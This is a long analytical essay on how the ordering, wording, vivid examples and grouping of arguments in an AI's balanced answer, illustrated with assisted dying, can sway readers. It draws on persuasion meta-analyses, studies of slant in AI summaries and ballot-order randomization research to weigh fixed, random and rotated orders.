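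Blondé and Girandola combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. Vivid messages were more persuasive than pallid ones, with an average *d* of 0.31 for attitudes and 0.39 for intentions to act. If ratings of assisted dying have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the earlier example, a *d* of 0.31 is about 6 points on the 100-point scale.

A few extreme results account for much of this effect. When Blondé and Girandola removed the outliers, the averages fell to 0.17 for attitudes and 0.22 for intentions, or about 3 and 4 points. They describe their findings as unchanged, which is true in that both averages remained clearly above zero, but the effect nearly halved.

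Missing studies may have raised the averages too. The meta-analysis leaves out 30 of the 57 qualifying articles because their full text or the necessary figures were unavailable. In particular, this excludes experiments reported as non-significant without the averages behind the result. Adding ten such experiments with an effect of zero to the 37 that measured attitudes would lower a simple average of 0.31 to 0.24. The smaller experiments also tended to report larger effects, which is a common sign that null results went unpublished. Blondé and Girandola judged such a bias unlikely because their test for it was not significant, but the result for attitudes was close (p = 0.07).

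The experiments also differ from balanced answers. Most compared a single vivid message with a single pallid one, and of the 37 that measured attitudes, all but three were about products or health. The mock trial by Reyes and colleagues is not among those three. The averages therefore give a rough estimate of how much an advertiser gains from a vivid advertisement, but they don't measure how much a reader's attitude shifts when a vivid case for one side is followed a paragraph later by a pallid case for the other.

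The effect was larger in experiments where participants remembered more of the message, which is consistent with the mock trial, though only eight of the experiments on attitudes measured this. It was also larger for positive subjects than for negative ones such as disease, so it may be below average for assisted dying. Whether the vivid details fitted the argument made no detectable difference. This doesn't refute Smith and Shaffer, because they varied fit within one experiment, whereas the meta-analysis compared experiments that also differed in many other ways.

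### Stories against statistics

A statistic usually summarizes many cases, so a reader who wants to know how often something happens should give it more weight than a story about one case. Freling and colleagues (2014) cite substantial research in which people rarely do this and are influenced more by the story. They include Taylor and Thompson's review in this evidence, although that review found little effect of vividness. The two conclusions are compatible because stories differ from statistics in ways other than vividness, such as having a sequence of events and a person the reader may identify with.

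Other evidence shows no consistent advantage for stories. Three experiments in Blondé and Girandola's collection compared statistics with a story or an anecdote. In one, with Dutch internet users, the story had a very large advantage (*d* = 2.22). In the other two, both with American students, the effects were 0.12 and −0.08, neither distinguishable from zero.

O'Keefe and Hoeken's review covers several choices that an AI makes about how to illustrate an argument. The last column of this table gives the chance that the next similar study would favour the option that does worse on average. This is a rough calculation from the review's figures, assuming that effects vary from study to study along a bell curve.

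| Choice | Studies | Average *r* | Prediction interval | Chance of a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid rather than pallid | 37 | 0.150 | −0.168 to 0.440 | 1 in 6 |
| Narrative rather than non-narrative | 34 | 0.067 | −0.107 to 0.237 | 1 in 5 |
| Identifiable rather than anonymous victim | 41 | 0.052 | −0.174 to 0.273 | 1 in 3 |
| Text with pictures rather than text alone | 20 | 0.056 | −0.240 to 0.342 | 1 in 3 |
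| Statistical rather than narrative evidence | 16 | 0.044 | −0.307 to 0.385 | 2 in 5 |
| More rather than less evidence | 31 | 0.225 | 0.040 to 0.395 | 1 in 100 |

Narratives do slightly better than non-narratives in the second row and slightly worse than statistics in the fifth. These results can both be true, because a non-narrative message needn't contain statistics, and the average advantage of statistics is too small to distinguish from zero. The fifth row comes from a 1997 meta-analysis, so it doesn't include the three experiments above. Neither narratives nor statistics seems to do reliably better than the other.

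The first row uses the same 37 experiments on attitudes as Blondé and Girandola's average, so it isn't independent support for their result.

### Predicting or correcting the lean of one text

In two experiments by Collins, Taylor and colleagues (1988), people rated vivid messages as more persuasive, but the messages did not change their attitudes any more than pallid ones did. An editor who judges an answer's lean by which side makes the stronger impression on them could therefore be confident that Ruth's story tilts the answer when it does not affect readers.

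The average effects are a poor guide to how a single text will affect readers, because nearly all the message choices in the 1,149 studies that O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed can make a message either more or less persuasive.

Specifying circumstances such as the medium or the audience has rarely made the direction of the effect predictable. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated 93 averages for one specified condition and 214 for combinations of two. In all but three cases in each group, the prediction interval included both positive and negative effects. For narratives in print, for example, the average was 0.055, but the interval extended down to −0.127. They accept that researchers may not have found the right conditions yet. Until somebody does, they advise people who write messages to choose the option that works better on average, without expecting it to work every time.

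That is reasonable advice for a campaigner, who sends many messages and wants to gain support overall. Balancing a single answer is harder. Suppose that adding a vivid story for one side moves readers toward it by 6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6 points between texts (both figures roughly match the first row of the table). An answer with a story for legalization and none against will then move readers toward legalization by 6 points on average, but in about one text in six it will move them the other way.

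The obvious correction is to add an equally vivid story to the other side, so that Tom's wedding balances Ruth's sponge. This reduces the average lean to zero. But the second story's effect is as uncertain as the first's, and if the two vary independently, their uncertainties add up. The typical size of the lean, measured as the root mean square, is

- with one story: √(6² + 6²) ≈ 8.5 points, from the average effect and its variation;
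- with two stories: √(6² + 6²) ≈ 8.5 points, from the variation in each story's effect.

Under these assumptions, adding the second story doesn't make a single answer more even, only the direction of its lean less predictable. This still helps an AI that answers the same question in many different ways, because the leans tend to cancel out across its answers instead of adding up on one side. The second story helps more if the two stories' effects rise and fall together, for instance because some subjects make all stories powerful. With a correlation of 0.5 between the effects, the typical lean falls to 6 points.

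Leaving out both stories would remove this source of imbalance, but readers would lose what they could learn from them about dying without being able to swallow, or about outliving a prognosis. The only direct way to find out how a particular answer affects readers is to test it on them. Each comparison takes hundreds of people, and if Reyes and colleagues were right about the delay, researchers would have to ask the same people again a few days later.

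An editor may find it easier to compare how much evidence each side cites. Messages with more evidence were more persuasive than messages with less (last row of the table), and this was one of only two choices in the review whose prediction interval excluded zero. If the case for legalization cites four pieces of evidence and the case against cites one, the editor can predict which way readers will lean with more confidence than from Ruth's story.

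## The choices an AI makes when it writes a balanced answer

Suppose an AI has already decided which six arguments about assisted dying to include. It still has to restate the question, pick a side to open with, group the arguments, word them, decide which ones get an example, and end somehow. At each step it can choose between versions that are both defensible but may affect readers differently:

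| Step | One version | Another version | Effect it can trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restating the question | "Should dying people be free to choose how they die?" | "Can the law allow this and still protect vulnerable patients?" | Emphasis framing |
| Choosing which side opens | The case for legalization | The case against | Primacy or recency |
| Grouping and counting | Pressure on patients as one argument | Pressure from relatives and pressure from the cost of care as two | One side seems to have more evidence |
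| Wording | "80 forecasts in 100 were right" | "20 forecasts in 100 were wrong" | Equivalence framing |
| Giving examples | Ruth, who can no longer swallow | Tom, who outlived his prognosis | Vividness and salience |
| Closing | "It depends how much we value personal freedom." | "It depends whether safeguards can work." | Emphasis framing and recency |

The wording of a user's question influences how an AI restates it. A user may write "assisted suicide" or "medical aid in dying", and the AI has to repeat that term, replace it or use it alongside another. The form of the question may also suggest an order. People talk about "pros and cons", so an AI may plausibly tend to open with the case for whatever the question proposes, though this tendency has not been measured. It would then put supporters of assisted dying first when someone asks "Should assisted dying be legal?" and opponents first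 when someone asks "Should assisted dying stay illegal?"

Splitting one argument into two adds no evidence, but a reader who sees four points on one side and three on the other may think it does. Alternating between the sides should weaken the order effect, compared with presenting all of one side before the other.

An AI that has to be brief must also leave something out. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) studied what remains when an AI shortens a text repeatedly. They asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash to share the important parts of a text with the next AI agent, a fresh copy of the same model. Each chain repeated this step 100 times, and they ran 100 chains for each text.

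One text was about allowing apartment buildings in neighbourhoods of single-family homes, and another about whether a university should host a controversial speaker. Each text had two arguments on each side, one strong and one weak. By the end of the chains, an average of 25% of the key ideas in the strong arguments survived, compared with 14% for the weak ones. When each argument went through a chain alone, strong and weak ones survived about equally well, so the gap came from competition between arguments. Arguments in favour and against survived at similar rates (19% and 20%).

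This is less reassuring than it sounds, because "strong" here partly meant familiar. Ghafouri and Ferrara classed arguments as strong if people readily raise them, and as weak if they were valid but less likely to come to mind. If one side of a dispute relies more on unfamiliar arguments, the same filter would hurt that side more. In the assisted-dying answer, it might remove the point that a supervised practice is safer than a covert one before it removes the argument from suffering.

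Closing sentences can disappear too. Another of their texts gave three perspectives on how organizations should use personal data and ended by saying that every approach has costs. After 100 steps, only 59% of the texts still acknowledged a trade-off, and an average of 0.91 of the three perspectives remained. The original described what different people think, but the model had added lists and headings that explained how the issue works. An AI judge still rated the final texts only 1.88 out of 5 for advocacy, but human readers' ratings of balance fell from 6.46 to 4.46 out of 7.

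The answer to a single question hasn't gone through 100 retellings, but most of the loss happened in the first 20, and AI agents do pass summaries to one another. The keyword-based count of surviving perspectives could also miss a perspective that the model had expressed in other words.

### Why some versions lean less than others

Every answer has some order and some wording. Some of these choices hardly affect readers, while others affect them a great deal, so one version of an answer can be more slanted than another.

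Suppose researchers write an answer that makes the case for legalization with Ruth's story and summarizes the other side as "concerns about vulnerable groups". They then write a second answer that gives opponents Tom's story and summarizes the case for legalization as "concerns about suffering". If support for legalization averages 56 among readers of the first answer and 46 among readers of the second, the choice of which side gets a story shifts average support by 10 points. Now suppose they give each side three plain sentences of the same length, and rewording either side in an equally plain way changes the average by only 1 point. The choice of wording then has a tenth of the effect that the choice of story had.

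The comparison measures how much readers' judgments depend on choices that an AI could just as easily have made the other way, so it doesn't require an undistorted opinion as a standard.

Order is harder to balance than wording. An AI can give both sides a percentage or both sides a story, but it has to present one side first, even if it then alternates between them. Even careful writing therefore leaves some order effect in a single text, unless readers don't respond to order.

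### Measurements of AI text

Researchers usually measure slant in AI writing by comparing a summary with its source. This is easier than judging a balanced answer written from scratch, because the source gives them something to check against.

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four language models summarize 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. To measure framing, they used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to label each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. On average, 21.86% of summaries had a different label from their source.

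To measure primacy, they cut each source into three equal parts and calculated how similar the summary was to each part. For this they used an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A summary counted as biased if

similarity to the beginning > similarity to the middle + 0.05.

On average, 5.94% of summaries met this condition.

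Both figures are plain averages over four models and two sets of texts. The models were small or old even then: GPT-3.5-turbo, two versions of Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Phi-3-mini. Phi-3-mini changed the sentiment of 34.5% of the Amazon reviews, while the other three changed 14.5% to 16%. So we can infer little about current models from these averages.

The framing score is also less alarming than it sounds. Most changes were to or from neutral. Complete reversals, from positive to negative or the other way, made up at most 4% of any model's summaries on either set of texts. In one example from Alessa and colleagues, a customer praises a tablet's apps, complains about its storage and decides to return it. The classifier called the review neutral and the summary negative, but the summary mentions all three points, so it's debatable whether it distorted anything.

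A high primacy score doesn't necessarily show bias. People often put their main point near the beginning, so a good summary may resemble the beginning most. The score also doesn't count summaries that lean toward the middle or the end, although average similarity was highest for the beginning. Two obvious corrections raised the score. When the researchers gave each third of a review an equal share of the summary, the score for Llama 3 8B rose from 7.0% to 15.1%. When they told the model to be an unbiased summarizer and not to omit any portion of the text, it rose to 22.9%. Either these corrections increased the bias or the score partly measures something else.

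At that stage, the researchers assumed such changes would affect readers and said they still needed to test this. The published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), added more models and an experiment with readers. The averages rose to 26.42% for framing and 10.12% for primacy.

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Summary readers said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for readers of the originals. The university and the paper both describe this as "32% more likely", but it is a difference of 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%. The researchers had picked summaries with extreme changes of framing, such as from negative to positive, so the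 result shows what the worst summaries can do and doesn't estimate the effect of a typical one.

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, looked for framing in a broader sense. They collected 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 AI systems and asked whether each presented the event through a particular interpretation. In one example, a human wrote that shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages, while an AI wrote that a "growing scandal" had hit the country. Both summaries may be compatible with the article, but the AI's wording tells readers how to feel about the event.

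Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed. Pastorino and Moosavi checked 320 of these votes against expert judgments and adjusted the framing rates for the errors they found. Experts agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" votes and disagreed with 16.3% of the "not framed" votes. Larger systems such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama often framed more than the human writers did. This was most common in political news, where the human rate was already about 53%, but it also happened in health and science, where the human rate was 31%.

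The smallest systems framed less than people, partly because their summaries were poor and garbled sentences can't frame much. Systems given extra training on this kind of summary also framed less than their ordinary counterparts, by 8 to 19 percentage points. This suggests that developers can change how much a model frames, which matters more for current models than the rates themselves, since the systems in the benchmark are now several generations old. Pastorino and Moosavi didn't test readers, and their yes-or-no measure doesn't show whether a system's framing favours one side. If an AI framed both halves of an answer on assisted dying equally strongly in opposite directions, the measure would flag both halves, but readers' views might not change.

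### What readers do with AI text

Several experiments have measured readers' opinions after they read AI text. In the largest, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated health topics. The pages had an AI summary at the top, one in the middle or none. Each summary took one side, stressing either benefits or harms.

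Readers who saw a summary moved toward the summary's side by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with people who saw none (*d* = 0.25 for benefits and 0.27 for harms). Putting the summary at the top instead of the middle added 0.17 for harms and 0.10 for benefits, though the increase for benefits was not statistically significant. Placement had no detectable effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported. Part of this modest placement effect could come from more people reading a summary at the top, rather than from the order in which they read it.

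Other experiments vary the source, the medium or the slant. In *From SERPs to Sound* (2026), people got search results and an AI-generated podcast in different sequences. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025) reports that chatbots with a partisan slant moved users toward that slant, even users who supported the other party. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a balanced answer in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Their participants judged two opposing AI-written cases and were right more often when the case for the true side came first (63% against 41%). However, the study used only four stories, each with a fixed order, so differences between the stories may explain the gap.

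None of these experiments swapped the two sides of one balanced answer and compared readers' opinions. Such an experiment would be inexpensive, because an AI could write the answer, a program could swap the halves, and the 400 readers from the example at the start would be enough to detect a moderately large effect. Until researchers do this on many topics, estimates for balanced AI answers have to come from trials, advertisements and ballots, which differ from an answer on a screen.

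### How the order of sources can pass into the answer

An AI with access to search reads other texts before it writes. If their order affects what it writes, the search tool's ranking can slant the answer before the AI makes any choices of its own.

Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, tested whether the order of source articles affects an AI's summary of them. The study used 120 news articles about abortion, sorted into 40 sets. Each set had one article that supported abortion rights, one that opposed them and one that was neutral. Ma gave every set to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in all six possible orders and asked for a neutral overview that represented all sides fairly. The overviews were slightly more similar in meaning to whichever article came first. Similarity did not differ between the second and third articles.

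The effect was small. Position explained 4% to 7% of the variation in similarity, and the effect was clear on only one of three measures. The other two, shared wording and factual support, showed no reliable difference. Ma also didn't record which side each overview opened with or whether readers found it slanted. The result shows that the order of sources can affect a text that is supposed to be neutral, but not that the effect is large enough for readers to respond to.

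Order also affects models when they have to choose an answer. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), researchers checked recent models by asking each model the same question 33 times, 21 times with the options in one order and 12 times with the order reversed. On average, models chose an option 2.1 percentage points more often when it was listed first. In 83% of cases, a model gave the same answer all 33 times, so order mattered only for a minority of questions, presumably those on which the model had no firm answer.

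GPT-5 mini behaved very differently from the average. It leaned toward the first option by 15.8 points when it restated its view in its own words, but toward the last option by 23.3 points when it had to answer yes or no.

Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, had found a similar reversal in older models, using a task adapted from the psychologist Solomon Asch's 1946 experiments on first impressions. The models read descriptions of job candidates that used the same six adjectives, three good and three bad, in different orders. When GPT-4o compared two candidates directly, it picked the one with the good adjectives first 65.5% of the time and the other 31% of the time. When it rated candidates one at a time, it usually gave both the same score, but it favoured the one with the good adjectives last more often than the other (23% against 9.5%). So a developer can't assume that a model's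 order effect on one task will go the same way on another.

Small models can be much more sensitive. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing an answer scale moved the average answers of a version of Phi-3-mini by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Wording affects models as well. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, rewrote thousands of moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas and counted how often a model changed its decision. In their main tests of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, descriptions that appealed to particular values changed 36% to 47% of decisions, while neutral paraphrases changed 18% to 22%. These models therefore change many decisions even when nobody is trying to frame the dilemma.

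Hwang and colleagues say that the rewritten versions preserve the facts, but this is sometimes doubtful. One changes "a post with harmful ideology" to "a contested idea raising an open debate", which drops the claim that the ideology is harmful. Vivid wording changed 9% to 17% of decisions, no more than paraphrasing did. If larger models behave similarly, a vivid article about Ruth may affect an AI less than an article that describes the whole issue as one of freedom.

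The arguments in the sources probably matter more than the order of the sources. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) gave nine leading models arguments on 107 contested issues and made them choose a side. All nine often changed sides depending on which arguments they were given. An AI that finds three articles for legalization and one against may therefore have more trouble writing a balanced answer than one that finds two on each side in an order that favors one of them.

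### When the user replies halfway through

Unlike the reader of a leaflet, someone talking to an AI can reply before seeing the second side. Suppose the AI gives the case for legalization and offers to continue, and the woman with the dying father writes, "I'd want him to have that choice." Her reply may act like the interim judgments that experimenters ask readers to make between two texts. This is an inference, since the experiments used answers to researchers' questions, not spontaneous replies.

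The direction of the order effect may depend on what the reader comments on. In the homeopathy experiments, people who rated the trustworthiness of the science after the first text and before the second moved toward the second text. In *First Impressions*, people gave opinions of the product itself, and the first source anchored their judgment.

A wish to be consistent, which may explain the homeopathy results, would explain this too, since someone who has just given an opinion on a product has a reason to keep it. By this reasoning, the woman's reply about her father should strengthen the influence of the side she read first, because in it she gives an opinion on the question itself. But everyone in *First Impressions* answered the questions at every stage, so the experiment can't show that answering them caused the anchoring.

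Her reply could also change the case against, because the AI reads it first and might soften the arguments out of tact or aim them at her father's situation. Two users who start with the same question could then read different arguments, not just the same arguments in a different order. Participants in *First Impressions* tended to underestimate how much the AI summaries had influenced them, so users may not notice these effects.

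### What guidance and tests can detect

The rules on proportionate attention and selective emphasis in OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec apply to several rows of the table above. An AI that follows them should not give one side four arguments and the other one without good reason, and it should not save its only vivid story for the side it favours.

However, a rule about proportion doesn't determine which side goes first. If two sides deserve equal attention, either order satisfies the rule, so an AI could follow it and still put supporters of legalization first in every answer.

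Tests of a model's opinions can also miss a habit of presenting the same side first. Triedman and Shmatikov shuffled the arguments that the models read, so that order would not distort the results, and recorded which side each model chose. This is a sensible way to measure a stance, but a model that chose each side half the time could still open every balanced answer with the same side. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's measure of argument salience is better suited to finding this habit because it includes where each argument appears.

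To test what determines which side an AI presents first, a tester could ask it about assisted dying many times, half the time as "Should it be legal?" and half the time as "Should it stay illegal?", and count which side opens the answer. If supporters' arguments always come first, the order depends on the topic. If the opening side changes with the question, the order depends on the user's wording, and the user probably didn't know they were choosing it.

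### One habit in every answer

Human writers also have to put one side first. The difference is that they don't all make the same choice. Suppose that going first is worth 2 points, so that each text leans 1 point toward whichever side opens. If 1,000 columnists with equally large readerships each toss a coin to decide the order, their leans mostly cancel out. Across all their readers, the typical lean is

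1/√1,000 ≈ 0.03 points.

If all those readers instead ask one AI that always opens with the same side, the lean is the full 1 point, about 30 times as large. Each reader is affected no more than before, but the effect on public opinion is larger because they are all pushed in the same direction.

Columnists don't really toss coins, of course. They read one another and learn the same conventions. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two writers' choices, the typical lean across *n* writers is

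√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With 1,000 writers and a correlation of only 0.1, this is already 0.32 points. Adding more writers barely helps, because the shared part of the habit never cancels out. The advantage of having many writers depends on how independent they are, and a single AI has almost none of it.

Using several AI companies' models would restore some variety in presentation, but perhaps not much. On 21 issues in Triedman and Shmatikov's tests, every model that took the full test chose one side at least 95% of the time, even without any arguments to read. For example, they all always agreed that AI is beneficial for society. Ghafouri and Ferrara found that texts with quite different tones turned into similar, moderately confident analyses as one model retold them. Neither result is about which side a model presents first, but both make it less likely that AI systems' habits of presentation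 are independent.

If the AI lets the wording of the question determine the order, the same side would not always go first. If 80% of people ask whether assisted dying should be legal and 20% ask whether it should stay illegal, the case for legalization opens four answers in five. With each answer leaning one point toward the side that goes first, the average lean is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points toward legalization. This is smaller than the lean from a fixed order, but it favours whichever side has persuaded more people to ask the question its way.

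One advantage of a shared habit is that a developer can find it and change it everywhere at once, which nobody can do with the habits of 1,000 columnists.

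## Randomizing the order: what it corrects and what it leaves

An AI that opens every answer on assisted dying with the same side moves all its readers in the same direction. Choosing the opening side at random would stop that. Election officials have varied the order of names on ballots for decades, and their methods differ in how much they rely on chance.

### Single draws, fresh draws and rotation

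A single draw randomizes the order once for everyone, while a fresh draw randomizes it again for each person. New Zealand councils can use either to order candidates' names on voting papers. The *Local Electoral Regulations 2001* call a single draw "pseudo-random order" and a fresh draw "random order". In 2022, 73% of councils used fresh draws, 25% listed candidates alphabetically and 2% used a single draw, according to Waikato Regional Council's *Order for regional council candidate names to be random* (2025).

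Rotation uses a planned set of orders so that every candidate occupies every position equally often. In the simplest version, as in California's statewide races, the top name moves to the bottom each time. South Korea changed how it orders candidates' names in elections for the heads of its provincial school systems (Lee and Song 2023, *Misleading Ballot Positions and Invalid Votes*). In 2010 every voter in a province saw the same randomly drawn order. Since 2014, officials have drawn an order and then rotated it through the province's districts.

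A single random draw still gives one candidate the full advantage of being listed first. Edwards (2015) points out in *Alphabetically Ordered Ballots and the Composition of American Legislatures* that rotation shares this advantage evenly, while a lottery only makes it unrelated to candidates' surnames.

An AI company could toss one coin for the question of assisted dying and use the result in every answer. Every reader would then see the same side first on that question, but over many questions the order wouldn't consistently favour, say, people who want the law changed. A program could instead toss a coin for each reader (a fresh draw) or alternate the order from one reader to the next (rotation).

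A random draw can also give candidates unequal chances of being listed first. Center for Civic Design's *Ballot Order* (2025), a guide for election officials, describes North Carolina's method of drawing one letter and starting the alphabet there. The guide's sample candidates are Cohen, Garcia, Li, Tawa and Williams. Tawa comes first if any of the eight letters from M to T is drawn, but Williams comes first only if U, V or W is drawn. North Carolina also decides at random whether to run the alphabet backwards, which makes the chances closer but still unequal. Over both directions, Li comes first 25% of the time and Williams 17%.

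An AI that shuffled individual arguments would have a similar problem whenever one side had more of them. With four arguments for legalization and two against, an argument for legalization would come first in two-thirds of answers.

### Which argument follows which

Six arguments can appear in 720 orders. A simple rotation uses only six of these and puts every argument in every position once, but it doesn't control which argument comes just before which. Suppose the argument about pressure on patients follows the argument from suffering in the original list. It will follow that argument in five of the six versions and open the answer in the sixth. If readers judge an argument partly by contrast with the one before, the rotation leaves that effect almost entirely in place.

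Listing each candidate first equally often can still leave one with an advantage when voters rank the candidates, a problem election officials met in Tasmania. The system there, Robson rotation, changes the order of names from one ballot paper to the next. Some voters number the names from top to bottom, and if the top candidate is eliminated, their votes pass to the second name. Hawkey (2008), in *A discussion paper on Robson rotation in Tasmania*, gives an example with five candidates and five versions of the ballot, each headed by a different candidate. Candidate D is second on the version that B heads, so once B is eliminated, D receives the top-to-bottom votes from two versions and every other remaining candidate receives them from one.

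This mattered more in the Australian Capital Territory, where 22.6% of a sample of votes in 1998 ran straight down a party's column. The territory's electoral commission concluded that such votes had helped two members win their seats. The territory now prints 60 versions of each column in its five-member electorates, according to Elections ACT's *Ballot Papers for the Legislative Assembly*. Five candidates can fill the top three places in 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 ways, and each version shows a different one. Tasmania compromised on fewer versions for its lower house. It uses twice as many as there are candidates in a column, according to *Proportional Representation*, a guide from ECANZ, the council of Australian and New Zealand electoral authorities.

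With six arguments, six carefully chosen orders are enough to balance immediate neighbours as well as positions. If the letters A to F stand for the arguments, one such set is

ABFCED, BCADFE, CDBEAF, DECFBA, EFDACB, FAEBDC.

Each letter appears once in each position and once immediately after each other letter. Sequences of three or more letters remain unbalanced, and balancing everything would require all 720 orders.

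Hawkey thought that printing every order was manageable for five or six names, but that thousands of versions would cause errors and delays. An AI has no printing costs, so it could draw from all 720 orders of six items. Rotation's remaining advantage is that it guarantees an even split in a small group. If a coin flip decides which side opens for each of 12 readers, the split is six and six only 23% of the time.

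### A million readers

Suppose a million people read an answer on assisted dying. Of those who read the supporters' case first, 52% favour legalization, compared with 48% of those who read it second.

| How the AI chooses the opening side | Readers who favour legalization |
|---|---|
| Always supporters | 520,000 |
| Always opponents | 480,000 |
| One draw for everyone | 520,000 or 480,000, with equal chances |
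| A fresh draw for each reader | About 500,000 |
| Alternating between readers | About 500,000 |

Suppose the same million people then voted in a referendum. If they had all read the arguments in the same order, whether fixed or drawn once at random, that order would decide the result. Drawing the order separately for each reader prevents this.

Randomizing the order for each reader doesn't make individual opinions any less dependent on it. If a million people read the arguments and support for one side differs by 4 percentage points between the two orders, at least 4% of readers, or 40,000 people, must hold a view that the other order would have reversed. If those 40,000 all adopt whichever side they read first, a fixed order puts them all on the same side, while randomizing puts about 20,000 on each. With the other readers evenly split, each side's total then typically differs from 500,000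 by only about 100 people (√40,000 ÷ 2), but the order still determines the opinions of all 40,000.

The true number could be much higher. Suppose 10% of readers adopt the side they read first and 6% adopt the side they read last, while 42% favour legalization whatever the order. Support is again 52% in one order and 48% in the other, but now the draw determines the opinions of 160,000 people. The two percentages alone are consistent with order determining the opinions of anywhere from 4% to 100% of readers.

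Randomizing the order balances its effect across readers, but each reader may still be swayed by the order they see. How much this matters depends on what the opinion is for. In a referendum, only the total counts. But a woman deciding what to say to her dying father isn't helped by the fact that another reader saw the arguments in the opposite order. She can at least be sure that nobody chose the order to influence her, which she couldn't be if a company picked the opening side.

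### When the total stays biased

Averaging over both orders removes the bias from the total only if going first is worth the same to each side. Suppose readers would split evenly if order had no effect. Going first gives supporters of legalization a lead of 6 points, but gives opponents a lead of only 2. Support is then 53% in one order and 49% in the other. A fresh draw produces an average of 51%, which leaves supporters ahead by

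(6 − 2) / 2 = 2 points.

This could happen if one side's arguments are easy to grasp while the other's need background. For instance, a reader who doesn't yet know what the law would allow may be less persuaded by the worry about pressure on patients.

In local elections in California, Freeder and colleagues found that being listed first added more to the vote shares of non-white candidates than of white ones. They estimated that it raised a non-white woman's chance of winning a seat by almost nine percentage points, compared with just under 2.5 for a white man. Giving candidates equal turns at the top would therefore help some more than others. Freeder and colleagues note that non-white candidates may also depend more on the random draw for ballot order.

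This leftover bias is very hard to detect in a two-sided answer. In the example, moving from second place to first is worth 4 points of support to either side, because whatever one side gains the other loses. Calculating the separate gains of 6 and 2 requires knowing that readers would have split evenly without an order effect, which nobody can observe. The same 53% and 49% would result if 51% of readers would have agreed with the supporters anyway, because they found their arguments slightly better, and going first added 2 points for either side. The 51% average would then be unbiased, unlike in the original example. The Californian comparison avoids this problem because it pools thousands of races, many with more than two candidates.

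### Patterns that survive random order

People can also respond to the layout of a page regardless of which item is where. In *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates*, Atsusaka (2024) studied ballots laid out as a grid, with candidates down the side and ranks across the top. A voter can fill in such a grid by drawing a shape, such as a diagonal or a zigzag, whoever the candidates are. Atsusaka calls this pattern ranking.

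Before the 2022 elections, 258 people in Oakland and 354 in Alaska ranked the real candidates in an online survey that listed the names in random order. Individual positions on the list made little difference. Of 264 estimated effects of list position on how a candidate was ranked, about 91% were not statistically significant.

Voters can fill in a grid for four candidates in 24 patterns. If everyone ranks by preference and the order of names is random, each pattern should appear on about 4.2% of ballots, however popular any candidate is. In the Alaskan surveys, some patterns were far more common than others, especially the straight diagonal. Respondents also ranked the same candidates twice, usually with the names listed in a different order the second time. In one race 31% drew the same pattern both times, and in the other 37% did, although at most 3% had seen the names in the same order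 twice.

Survey respondents may take less care than voters. Alaska rotates the order of names across its 40 state house districts, so Atsusaka could check the actual Senate election by comparing districts where a given ranking formed the diagonal with districts where it didn't. The difference suggests that on about 0.6% to 3% of ballots, voters marked the diagonal without regard to the names. This estimate covers only voters who ranked all four candidates.

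Atsusaka concludes that layout can affect results even when the order is fully random. The danger is smaller than under a fixed order because random order spreads the patterned ballots evenly across candidates on average. If 3% of voters marked patterns in a two-way contest that would otherwise end 60 to 40, the result would be 59.7 to 40.3, which reflects voters' preferences slightly less accurately.

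Readers of a balanced answer could have a habit comparable to that of people filling in a grid. If an AI numbers six arguments from 1 to 6, some readers may treat number 1 as the most important regardless of its content. Shuffling the arguments changes which one benefits but doesn't change the habit.

### What random order costs readers

Some arguments reply to others. Suppose one of the six is that relatives may put pressure on patients, and another is that doctors can interview each patient alone. A full shuffle puts the reply before the objection half the time and directly after it only one time in six. A simple rotation works better here because it keeps the reply directly after the objection in five versions out of six, although keeping the same arguments next to each other also makes it a poor way to balance contrast effects.

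Random order also gives different answers to two people who ask the same question. In the Scottish Government's *Electoral reform*, an analysis of a public consultation, 81% of those who answered wanted to change the alphabetical order of candidates in local elections, but organizations were evenly divided. Critics gave the example of an elderly couple who receive different postal ballots and get confused. They also expected problems for voters with dyslexia or learning disabilities.

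PMN News' *Fairer or harder?* reports that Auckland's councillors rejected random order for similar reasons. Officials said it could make names harder to find and voting slower. Councillor Lotu Fuli called it one more barrier for people whose first language isn't English, though officials had not studied the effect on them separately. Arguing for random order, Councillor Julie Fairey cited a local race in which fewer than ten votes separated the winner with the fewest votes from a candidate whose name came later in the alphabet.

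Most of this applies less to an AI's answer, where readers aren't searching for a name they already know. But if the order of the arguments were randomized, a couple comparing answers on assisted dying might think the AI had told them different things, and a user who asked twice might think it had changed its mind. Researchers and journalists would also find it harder to check what the AI tells people.

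A computer program repeats a random draw exactly if it starts from the same number, called a seed. So the Center for Civic Design isn't quite right that a computer won't produce the same result twice, which is one of its reasons for preferring lottery machines. An AI company could store the seed with each answer so that an auditor could confirm that the order was random.

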